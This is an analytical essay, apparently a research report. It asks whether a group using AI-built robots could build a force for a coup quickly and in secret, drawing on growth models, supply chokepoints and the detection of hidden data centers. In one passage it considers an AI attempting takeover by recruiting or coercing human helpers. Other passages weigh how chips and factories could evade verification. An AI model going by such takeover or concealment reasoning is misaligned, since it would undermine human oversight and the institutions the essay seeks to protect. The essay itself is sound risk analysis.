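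Skydio had already moved most of its supply chain out of China, but its batteries still came from there. In *China's Sanctions on Skydio*, its chief executive, Adam Bry, told customers that the company had a substantial stock and was already developing other suppliers. But he did not expect new batteries until the following spring, so Skydio shipped each drone with only one. The sanctions reduced how long customers could keep flying but did not stop Skydio from making drones.

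By May 2025, Skydio was delivering drones to the US Army and had shipped its 55,000th drone, according to a company announcement in ASDNews, *Skydio Delivers the 1st Systems for Tranche 2 of the US Army* (2025). That August, Forisha (2025) described the company's supply chain as completely independent in *Mark Valentine on How Sanctions Made Skydio Supply Chain Independent*, a summary of a podcast with a Skydio executive. Skydio therefore seems to have recovered in six to ten months, although a podcast summary is weak evidence for the later date. By April 2026, Bry was describing production capacity as the company's main constraint, according to JBizNews' *Skydio CEO Declares Full Commitment to U.S. Manufacturing Amid China Sanctions*.

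Skydio's supply problem was fairly easy to solve. It affected one part, batteries, which Skydio had in stock and other Asian countries also make. A company that suddenly lost access to Chinese magnets would have far fewer alternative suppliers.

### How far Ukraine has replaced Chinese parts

Ukraine has a strong reason to find suppliers outside China, because China is also an important source of parts for Russia. It has built up its own production of drone components, with much cheaper labour than in the United States. One manufacturer told Steckler that it pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American worker earns. But in August 2026, more than four years into the full-scale war, Steckler reported that Ukraine still needed some Chinese parts.

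The United States restricts Chinese components in its weapons, and one drone manufacturer claimed to Steckler that this makes the components for drones built there "literally 100 times more expensive". Despite the restrictions, many drones on the Pentagon's approved list still contain Chinese motors, batteries and controllers.

Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so it cannot pay many times more for each one. A rich group that wanted only a few thousand drones could afford the higher price. According to JBizNews, the US Army agreed to pay more than $52 million for over 2,500 Skydio drones, or about $21,000 each. At that price, 10,000 drones would cost around $210 million, which a leading AI company could afford.

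### Who can use the chokepoint

China can slow down a Western group that wants to build its own robots for a coup by refusing to sell it magnets, but the government under threat doesn't control that decision. China cut off supplies to Skydio over its sales to a Taiwanese fire service, so there is little reason to expect it to use this power to protect American democracy. It might prefer to let a rival fall into chaos, or to make a deal with the plotters.

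The controls also treat civilian and military buyers differently. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China still forbids exports to American military users, even while the bans on minerals are suspended. A company that makes warehouse robots may therefore get parts that a president's weapons suppliers cannot. The company can also buy batteries, cameras and motors designed for ordinary products, or finished robots.

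Stockpiles weaken the chokepoint further because robots need little of the scarcest material. Even if each humanoid contained 4 kilograms of magnets, 50,000 humanoids would need only 200 tonnes, or about 0.3 percent of the magnets China exported in 2025. The IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of at-risk rare-earth and magnet imports for every country outside China would have a net operating cost of only about $200 million. A company that planned ahead could store enough for its first robots but would need new supplies to keep expanding.

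The chokepoint doesn't constrain China's own leaders, who have most of the world's magnets, batteries and robot factories at home. The main thing they lack is a secure supply of the most advanced chips, and controls on those can be evaded. Steckler reports that Russia gets Nvidia's Jetson chips for its drones through grey-market suppliers. The head of a Chinese robot company is in a much weaker position, because officials can order his suppliers to stop deliveries, as they did with Skydio's.

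## Could robots that build robots shorten the build-up?

Every build-up in the historical record needed people. Ford had to train riveters for Willow Run, and the government had to house them. Robots that could do all of this work would remove that limit, because factories could make their own workers, which could then build more factories. Researchers call the rapid growth that might result an "industrial explosion". If each round of building were short enough, the skeptics' premise that building a force takes years would no longer hold.

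### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described this process in *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published in May 2025. They called it a rough research note and warned that they were less confident in its methods and conclusions.

Forethought's note expects the process to begin with people still doing the manual work while AI instructs them, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones. Better instructions might double the average worker's output, and better management might triple the average firm's. The number of manual workers might also double as AI takes over office jobs. Together, these changes would increase physical output roughly tenfold, which the forum version of the note expects within a few years. But the estimate covers only workers and management, and making ten times as many cars also takes about ten times as much steel,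 however well AI directs the workers.

In the next stage, robots replace the workers. A large set of factories would together make every part of every machine they contain, rather than any single robot copying itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoids, because most equipment today suits human bodies, but later machines could take any useful shape. AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* goes further and calls the idea of humanoids simply taking people's places in factories cartoonish.

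Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such factories could at first double the number of robots in about a year, compared with six years for the world's most recent doubling. One of their two methods compares the annual output of American manufacturing with the value of its buildings and machines. Output is worth about half as much as this capital, so the capital would need about two years to reproduce itself. They think that round-the-clock work and better management could cut this to a year or less.

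The other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A robot that works day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would require building new factories in weeks and recovering their cost almost at once, so the estimate rises to between one and two years. Savings on human engineers and managers then lower it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method.

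The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than big ones, and fruit fly populations can double in days, so Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time. Epoch AI agrees that fruit flies show physical things can double very quickly, but considers them weak evidence about what AI could build. Fruit flies can't make industrial parts such as gearboxes, and nobody yet knows how long it would take to design a tiny machine that can.

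### From 10,000 robots to a million

Suppose a group has 10,000 robots that can do all the work of making more, and it wants a million. That is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings, since 2^6.6 is about 100. The build-up would therefore take about 6.6 times the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Time to reach 1 million | Robots one year before that |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13.3 years | 707,000 |
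| 1 year | 6.6 years | 500,000 |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 250,000 |
| 3 months | 1.7 years | 62,500 |

The last column matters for anyone trying to stop the group. A year before it reaches its goal, the group has half a million robots if the number doubles every year, but only 62,500 if it doubles every three months. With the faster doubling, a government that takes a year to react therefore has to start when the group has far fewer robots.

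Growth might also speed up as robots become cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how costs fell in other industries as production rose, and expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the group reaches a million in 4.7 years instead of 6.6. It would take two years if the doubling time halved after every doubling, and 5.8 years if it halved after every five.

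Doubling capacity every three months is hard to reconcile with how long factories take to build. Even if every new factory were ready in eight months, as Tesla's Shanghai factory was, a group growing at that rate would need more than five times as much factory space under construction as in use. It could avoid this only by finding existing buildings or learning to build much faster.

Yearly doubling, however, is slower than ordinary companies have been managing. Denain and Rivière found that humanoid output was doubling every six months. That pace may not last, but it shows that an industry this small can grow quickly without using robots to build robots. Making a million simple humanoids would take two years of the world's current supply of precision gearboxes, so at this scale the group needs more gearboxes, and it matters little whether people or robots make them. Robots that build robots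 matter more to a group that wants tens of millions of robots or as few human workers as possible.

### How Binder calculates the growth rate

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates treat manufacturing as a single whole. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), analyzes the American economy industry by industry. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, and can therefore operate robots, but that there is no other new technology.

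He starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. They show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium, and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and machines that each industry owns. The latest detailed set covers 2017.

Binder then supposes that the economy puts everything it makes back into production. (Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.) In symbols, this means

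*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* lists what each industry produces in a year. *Ax* is the materials, energy and services that the industries use up, and *Dx* is what they need to replace worn-out equipment. *Bx* is all the buildings and machines they need to produce *x*, so *gBx* is the new capital they must add to grow at rate *g*. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest growth rate an economy can sustain, called the von Neumann growth rate, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

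Suppose that, in a single industry, $100 worth of machines can cover its own materials and wear for a year and also produce $56 worth of new machines. Then *g* is 0.56 a year. The new machines start producing too, so the stock doubles in about 1.2 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.56).

Binder models the replacement of human labour by charging each industry for robots and computing instead of wages. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* gives the resulting growth rates, and the doubling times follow from them.

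| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing replace labour | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| The same, with factories running day and night | 0.79 | 0.9 years |

Paying for robots and computing barely slows growth. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. The economy still needs about a year to double because the power stations, steelworks and machine shops must double too. Forecasts that infer the growth of a whole robot economy from a robot's payback time leave out most of what the economy has to build.

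Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but Binder's estimate is still well under two years. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so even much more expensive ore wouldn't slow the rest of the economy much. Oil depletion would matter more, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years. If people kept half of all output for themselves, the economy would double every 20 months.

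Binder considers these figures conservative because they assume 2017 production methods. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* points out that factories currently spend money on equipment needed only for human workers, and buy machines that last for decades. An economy that doubled every year could skip that equipment and accept shorter-lived machines. Epoch AI also describes Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks, but a whole economy can't grow that fast unless every other essential industry keeps up.

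### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and energy. The United States makes mostly services and consumer goods, so it would first have to change what it produces. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest way to do this without letting living standards fall. He uses energy output as a rough measure of the economy's size, because every industry needs energy and energy production is slow to expand. The table leaves out construction delays.

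| Energy output compared with today | Current working hours | Factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With realistic delays and some growth in consumption, the first doubling takes four to five years even if factories run day and night. The second takes about two more years. If it took a year to bring new capital into use and people saved just 30 percent of output, the first doubling would take almost seven years.

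Even an optimistic model has a slow start, which supports the skeptics more if the goal is to outproduce a country than if it is to build a million robots. In Binder's model, machinery and metal output double within months because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth requires. With factories running day and night, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, so it must pass one million well before that. But these robots are building the economy, so a group that takes a large share of them out of the factories to serve as guards will have fewer robots later.

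Binder also measures the build-up from the day AI can do all the work, and assumes that a single planner then directs every industry perfectly. In reality, investors would hesitate, and there would be mistakes on the first automated building sites. Binder acknowledges that this would add time, but expects industry to have shifted towards automation before that day, which would save some time.

### When will AI stop needing people?

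All these models assume full automation, and it is much less clear when, or whether, that will happen. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a demanding version as a milestone, a population of AIs that could survive and keep growing even if every human disappeared. In her debate with Lee, Cotra says this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

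In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that AI will automate its own research first. She expects AIs to be able to make at least some progress on AI research without people within the next couple of years. A couple of years after that, they would contribute more than people do, and within another year people would only slow them down. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. She thinks automating the production of AI, from mines to chips, would then mainly require deploying these systems widely and manufacturing enough robots and other machines for them to control. Skeptics say this manufacturing takes years, so her forecast depends on models like Binder's being roughly right.

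Lee's reasons come mostly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are basically wheeled boxes that bring people lunch. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't close to that. He suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. Even after somebody builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, he expects that getting to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones will take 10 to 20 years.

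**Durability.** Lee's example is a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, put this problem in mathematical form. Robots that make robots increase in number by themselves only if

(*r*/*δ*) × e^(*Ka*) > 1

where *r* is how many new robots each robot helps make in a year and *δ* is the share that retire each year. The remaining factor allows for robots becoming more or less productive as their number, *a*, grows. If that factor is 1, the population grows at the rate *r* − *δ*. To double every year, robots that last five years must each make about 0.9 new robots a year. Robots that last six months must make 2.7, and robots that last a week must make about 53. Zaccone and colleagues had no data from which to estimate *r*, because no such robots exist yet, so their work gives a condition for growth and leaves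 open whether anybody will meet it.

Repair is usually much cheaper than replacement, so the one-week case is less hopeless than it sounds. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that planes are useful even though they can't heal themselves the way birds can.

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. So much of the knowledge is tacit, held by people who know how to set up one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs by then because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by reading and experimenting. Human plotters could keep employing the specialists, so they don't need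 either reply to be true.

Lee expects robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and leave people with the rest, such as crawling through a narrow space to connect a cable. These tasks are spread all over the world, and those at a mine in Chile have to be done by someone in Chile. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor.

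That works for a country, assuming people are willing to move and retrain. But if a small group's factories do the work of a million people and one task in 20 still needs a human, the group employs 50,000 people who can strike, quit or talk. At one task in 100, it still employs 10,000. Cotra makes the related point in the debate that once AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, an AI trying to take over might be able to find enough willing helpers or coerce people into helping.

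### Would chips hold everything up?

Advanced chips might be the hardest product to scale up. Cotra says AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's leading chips, and that it isn't expanding fast enough for the demand she expects. She sees this as a reason to expect heavy investment in automating chip factories. Lee doubts automation would help much if the real shortage is of people who know how to solve unusual problems.

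Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate in his model. Delay is the bigger worry, because a chip factory needs extremely specialised equipment from a handful of suppliers, and more money may not get it delivered any sooner. When Binder models delays in the transition, he applies the same delay to every industry, so the model can't show what happens if chip factories take much longer than everything else.

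This is a good reason to doubt that the world could quickly go from millions of robots to billions, but a weaker objection to one million robots, because the group would probably already have a lot of chips. If Forethought is right about how many copies of a human-level system a leading AI company could run by 2030, the company could control a million robots from its existing data centres, though this would leave less computing power for its customers.

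### Can one company grow as fast as an economy?

Binder's growth rate is for a group of hundreds of industries that supply one another. A robot company operates in only a few of them, so the rate may not apply to it.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder considers a related scenario in which investors build a separate robot economy, reinvest all its profits and add a fixed share of national income every year. If they add 13 percent, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, the robot economy matches the existing one in around five years. If they add only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve. In the United States, 0.1 percent is roughly $30 billion a year, which is within reach of a very large company. Cutting the annual investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because most of the growth comes from compounding.

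This hypothetical robot economy grows at the full rate from its first day, whereas a real company would start with some assembly plants and data centres and would have to buy its gearboxes, magnets, steel and machine tools. While the company is small, buying from others lets it grow much faster than the economy around it, because suppliers have some output to spare and investors will lend against future profits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that outside investment could make robot numbers grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow, and that they could double within months even without it.

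Once the company is buying most of the world's gearboxes, it can grow only as fast as the gearbox makers do. They can also raise their prices, demand a share of the profits or refuse to sell. The company could stop depending on outside suppliers by building its own version of every industry it buys from, but that would take a long time and an enormous number of new sites.

Getting robots to build robots might not be worth the effort if the goal is a million of them. At Binder's price of $30,000 each, they would cost $30 billion, and a company with that much money could order them from ordinary factories over several years. The industrial explosion is therefore more useful to somebody who wants to dominate the world economy than to somebody who wants to hold a capital city.

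### Converting car factories

Kokotajlo expects this to go much faster. In his interview with Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025, he imagines a wealthy company with superintelligent AI that buys car factories or partners with their owners. The company converts the factories to make factory robots, mining robots, construction robots, autonomous vehicles and the machine tools for more factories. He thinks a robot economy could emerge within months. He expects doubling times of weeks or even hours to be physically possible in the long run, since grass doubles in weeks and algae in hours.

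The claim about car factories is the most plausible part, since it fits the conversion times Denain and Rivière collected. But the converted plants would still need gearboxes, and Kokotajlo himself thinks producing enough robots will be a bigger bottleneck than teaching AI to operate them.

He also expects the company to begin by hiring millions of people in special economic zones, with AI coaching unskilled workers through every step over their phones. This might get around a shortage of trained workers, but it would make the project one of the largest employers in the world. The company would need permission from the government that set up the zones.

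### What the growth models leave out

Binder's calculation makes it hard to argue that physical limits alone would keep a robot economy growing slowly for decades, but it gives no probability that such an economy will exist. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because Binder starts from AI that can do everything people do. He says current systems aren't close and nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

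The models don't account for secrecy. Their growth rates depend on mines, power stations, steelworks and construction expanding together across a whole country. A group that had to hide its factories could not buy from every supplier or build wherever it was cheapest, so it would grow more slowly than the models suggest.

They also assume consent. In Binder's model, no supplier refuses to sell to the planner and no government refuses a permit. Binder discusses regulation separately, arguing that if one state bans the robots, its neighbours will welcome them and get rich, and that if America holds back, China may not. This is a good argument that some government will allow a robot economy, but not that it would let one company keep sole command of the robots, especially after seeing how quickly their number was growing.

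A head of state can get consent much more easily. Competition with other countries gives him a respectable reason to build as fast as possible, because in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Binder warns that full automation could free rulers from depending on citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, much as oil money already does in some countries.

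## Could a military build-up be kept secret?

The growth models assume that factories can expand in the open. The skeptics' fourth premise is that factories couldn't expand in secret, because outsiders can see a build-up happening. History mostly supports this premise for large programmes, which outsiders usually noticed. But they often couldn't tell what they were seeing, and when they could, they rarely stopped it.

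### What gives a build-up away

Building a factory means clearing the ground, pouring concrete and running roads and power lines to the site, all of which is visible from space. The American company Planet photographs almost all of the world's land about once a day at a resolution of roughly 3 metres, which is enough to show a new building. The sharpest commercial photos have a resolution of about 30 centimetres and show individual cooling units on a roof. Maxar, now called Vantor, says its satellites can photograph some places up to 15 times a day. Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. Spy satellites take even sharper photos. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a photo of an Iranian launch site that outside analysts judged to show details of 10 centimetres or less.

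None of these satellites can photograph what is under a roof, so investigators combine the pictures with other evidence.

| Sign | What outside investigators can use | What a state can add |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Commercial satellite photos, building permits | Spy satellites, inspections |
| Power and heat | Cooling equipment, new power lines | Electricity records, better thermal images |
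| Parts and imports | Trade data, company reports | Complete customs and supplier records |
| Hiring | Job advertisements, online profiles | Tax and visa records |
| Money | Company accounts, property registers | Bank records |
| Tests | Neighbours' videos, flight notices | Radar, intercepted radio signals |
| Informants | Leaks to journalists | Spies, witnesses with legal protection |

The research group Epoch AI uses this approach to study data centers. According to its *Methodology*, it finds sites through news reports and satellite photos, then looks for permits and company disclosures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite photos as an independent check because companies can leave things out of their disclosures.

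Outsiders could estimate the size of one Google data center fairly precisely but had to guess who was using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the Omaha site has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 199,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), and cost $9 billion. It names Google DeepMind as the user but labels this speculative.

Suppliers and their other customers can also notice a build-up without seeing the site. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report predicting that if China were quietly building data centers, foreign customers would face unexplained longer waits for Chinese generators and transformers. Delays in precision gearbox orders could reveal a robot build-up in the same way. A group making 50,000 humanoids in a year would need about a tenth of the world's planetary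 reducers, and other robot makers would probably ask why their orders were late. But an ordinary robot boom would cause the same delays.

### How secret programmes came out

The table compares five military programmes that governments tried to hide, or at least did not announce.

| Programme | Size | Time hidden | How it came out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Secret air and tank schools, then a whole air force | Parts of it for over a decade, until 1935 | Journalists, politicians and foreign intelligence | Protests, but no intervention |
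| Manhattan Project | About 130,000 workers at its peak | Three years from the public, much less from the Soviet Union | Soviet spies | The United States finished the bomb |
| Soviet biological weapons | Tens of thousands of staff | About 15 years | An anthrax leak in 1979, a defector in 1989 | Russia admitted it in 1992 |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | Space for about 3,000 centrifuges | Several years | Western intelligence | Exposure in 2009, sanctions, American bombing in 2025 |
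| Chinese missile silo fields | About 300 silos | Roughly a year for the first field | Independent analysts with commercial photos | China continued building |

Germany never kept its rearmament very secret. The Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force or tanks, so in the 1920s its army trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The Manchester Guardian reported on this cooperation in 1926. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy about a third the size of Britain's.

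The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed secret from Germany and Japan, and most of its workers didn't know what they were making. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, took this secrecy as a sign that they were probably working on a bomb, and warned Stalin. Soviet spies also got detailed designs from inside the project. The paper *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* judges that the spying sped up the Soviet bomb only slightly, though even that may have mattered strategically.

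The Soviet biological weapons programme is a better precedent for hiding what a facility is for. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons, and it put much of the work in institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. Western governments knew many of the buildings existed. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. Western governments didn't learn the full scale of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

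The Chinese silos were much easier to interpret. In June 2021 Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, of the Middlebury Institute in California, announced that they had found about 120 silos under construction in a desert near Yumen. Such a search once required a superpower's intelligence service, but the two researchers did it with a subscription to Planet's satellite photos. The builders had covered the holes with large domes, whose regular pattern stood out in the photos. Other analysts found two more fields within weeks.

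This list makes detection look more reliable than it is, because a programme that nobody ever found can't be on it. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and took them apart before President F. W. de Klerk confirmed their existence in 1993. Other governments had suspected the programme, but they might still be uncertain about it if he had kept quiet. The list is probably more misleading about small programmes than big ones. Many archives have been opened since 1945 because governments lost wars or collapsed, and an unknown project with 100,000 workers would probably have turned up in one of them, but a workshop with fifty people might not have.

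### How likely is a hidden AI project to be found?

Researchers have studied hidden data centers in more detail than hidden robot factories, because countries might agree to limit AI and would then want to catch anyone who cheated. A group hiding its whole build-up would need to hide a data center too.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say they think investigators can find most data centers down to about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Sites that size normally have cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look odd next to a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth as large can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. In the one test they rely on, a program that looks for data centers in satellite photos found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

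That test is about recognising a data center, which somebody can do only after looking in the right place. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that it may never hear of some obscure sites and that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

The estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although 100,000 would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the analysis uses only public research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching power grids, because 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. It adds that a builder might generate the power covertly, since some naval reactors are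 large enough. A navy could perhaps do this, but a company would struggle to acquire a reactor in secret.

Construction is often harder to hide than the finished site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed data center with as much computing power as 100,000 H100s might stay completely hidden while running, but that investigators who watched shipyards and cable-laying ships would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply data centers, because a data center needs many specialised parts besides chips.

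Counting chips is another way to look for hidden ones. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has found the buildings for only 15 percent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project estimated how much computing power a state could hide in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI. If China started diverting chips a year before the deal, the group's 80 percent range is that it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, is more than seven times the computing power of Google's Omaha site. These estimates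 are quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. The team says its members' intuitions about hidden projects differed and that it is still very uncertain. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's conclusion that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than ten years to turn it into a decisive advantage. That is reassuring about a contest between superpowers, but a group planning a coup could need far less computing power.

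Chip smuggling gives some evidence of how much hardware can move undetected. American law restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half were never publicly reported. C4ADS (2026), a research group that tracks illicit trade, used trade records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth only $13.4 million in total.

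Inspections can fail too. American prosecutors allege that three men diverted servers to China and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. But chip smuggling is weak evidence that anybody could hide a robot factory, because a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars fits in a suitcase, while robots and the machines that make them are much bulkier for their price.

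### Would automation keep the secret?

Forethought expects automation to make secrecy much easier, because there would be no human workers to reveal the build-up. In its scenario, the company replaces all its employees before it makes any weapons.

Informants such as Pasechnik are often the best source on what a building is for, so losing them would make that harder to discover. They may also become more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but also flood the world with false information, which will make human sources more important.

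But cranes, power lines and late gearboxes would still be there. A simple model shows how much difference the workers make. Suppose *N* people know about the project, each has a chance *p* of revealing it in any year, and outsiders have a separate chance *q* of noticing other signs. The chance that the secret survives *t* years is about

e^(−*Npt*) × (1 − *q*)^*t*

Suppose *p* is one in 100,000 and *q* is 30 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two risks combine.

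| People who know | Secret survives a one-year build-up | Secret survives a three-year build-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 42% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 25% |
| 100 | 70% | 34% |

Removing nearly all the workers raises the chance of keeping a three-year build-up secret from 8 to 34 percent, but no further, because outsiders can still notice the site. Finishing in one year with all 50,000 workers raises it slightly more. Forethought expects AI to do both, which would raise the chance to 70 percent and is the strongest part of its argument. But building the same factories in a third of the time means having about three times as many under construction at once, so outsiders would be more likely to notice in any given year.

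Automation also leaves people who could talk about the factory, including those who sell the land, deliver the steel, insure the building and lend the money. They may not know what the factory is for, but most people on the Manhattan Project didn't know its purpose either. A company that suddenly dismissed its whole workforce while it kept expanding would attract attention for that alone.

A small arsenal would be easier to hide. Ukraine got over a hundred small drones into Russia before Operation Spider Web in June 2025, even though Russia was at war and had every reason to look for them. An automated workshop that makes a few thousand drones needs little space or power, and it might never show up in a satellite photo. The premise that others can see the build-up is therefore weak for a few thousand drones, though it is strong for an industry that makes a million robots.

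### Building openly and converting late

A rich company can build robot factories openly, sell the robots to warehouses and decide later to use them to seize power, as the chief executive in Forethought's scenario does. There may be no plot to discover while the factories are going up, because he might not yet have made that decision.

Arms inspectors know this problem from nuclear energy. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors who know where the machines are still can't know what the owner will do with them next year. Negotiators therefore think about breakout time, the time a country would need to make enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The 2015 agreement let Iran keep some centrifuges but aimed to keep its breakout time at about a year, to give other countries time to respond.

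For robots, too, the important comparison is between the time a company would need to turn its peaceful robots into a usable force and the time the state needs to react. Refitting a car plant to make robots takes most of a year and is easy to see. Existing robots might need only new software and some weapons, and a software update would not show up in photographs. A country could therefore watch a robot industry grow for five years and still get only a few weeks' warning before somebody misused it.

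A secret build-up would still leave some signs. Governments license explosives and firearms, so purchases by a company that makes warehouse robots would look strange, and live weapons tests are noisy. Auditors could also compare how many robots a company makes with how many it delivers, because a large unsold stock under the company's own command is a reason to ask questions. These signs would expose a build-up only if somebody had the right to ask about them before there was evidence of a crime.

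### Who would act on a warning?

All five programmes in the table belonged to states, which had armies to protect them. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is a closer precedent for a private group. In the early 1990s it built a plant to make the nerve gas sarin at its compound near Mount Fuji. It also planned to make about a thousand automatic rifles but got little further than a prototype. Neighbours complained about strange smells in July 1994. Police later found chemical traces of sarin in the soil, and a newspaper reported this on 1 January 1995. The police were wary of moving against a registered religion and were still preparing a raid when the cult released sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March, killing 13 people. Police searched the compound two days later.

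Aum never came close to controlling Japan, and its trouble making rifles supports the skeptics' view of manufacturing. But the police had about eight months of warning and still acted too late, against a group with far fewer lawyers and allies than a leading AI company would have. Aum also attacked partly because it expected a police raid, and a company head with a half-built force might do the same.

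Officials also have good reasons to hesitate. Almost all robot factories will have no part in a secret build-up, so most alarms from even a very accurate warning system would be false. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, which has made governments and voters more suspicious of claims about secret weapons. A company that employs many people and supplies the army can also argue that raiding its factories would help a foreign rival.

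If the builder is a head of state, the people who are supposed to investigate may work for him. During the Second World War, Senator Harry Truman ran a committee that looked for waste in military spending. In 1943 it came across a huge, unexplained construction site in Washington State, where the Manhattan Project was building a plant to make plutonium. The secretary of war asked Truman to drop the inquiry, and he did. He learned what the plant was for only when he became president. The secrecy was legitimate, but the same request would work for a president who was building a personal guard.

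A ruler can also punish people who reveal a build-up. In 1931 a German court sent the editor Carl von Ossietzky to prison because his magazine had exposed the secret air force. Foreign governments and analysts would be harder to silence. But American satellite companies depend heavily on government contracts, and their licences let the government restrict what they photograph in an emergency. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial satellite photos it had been supplying. And even if a foreign government discovered a president's private army and published the evidence, it couldn't arrest the people involved.

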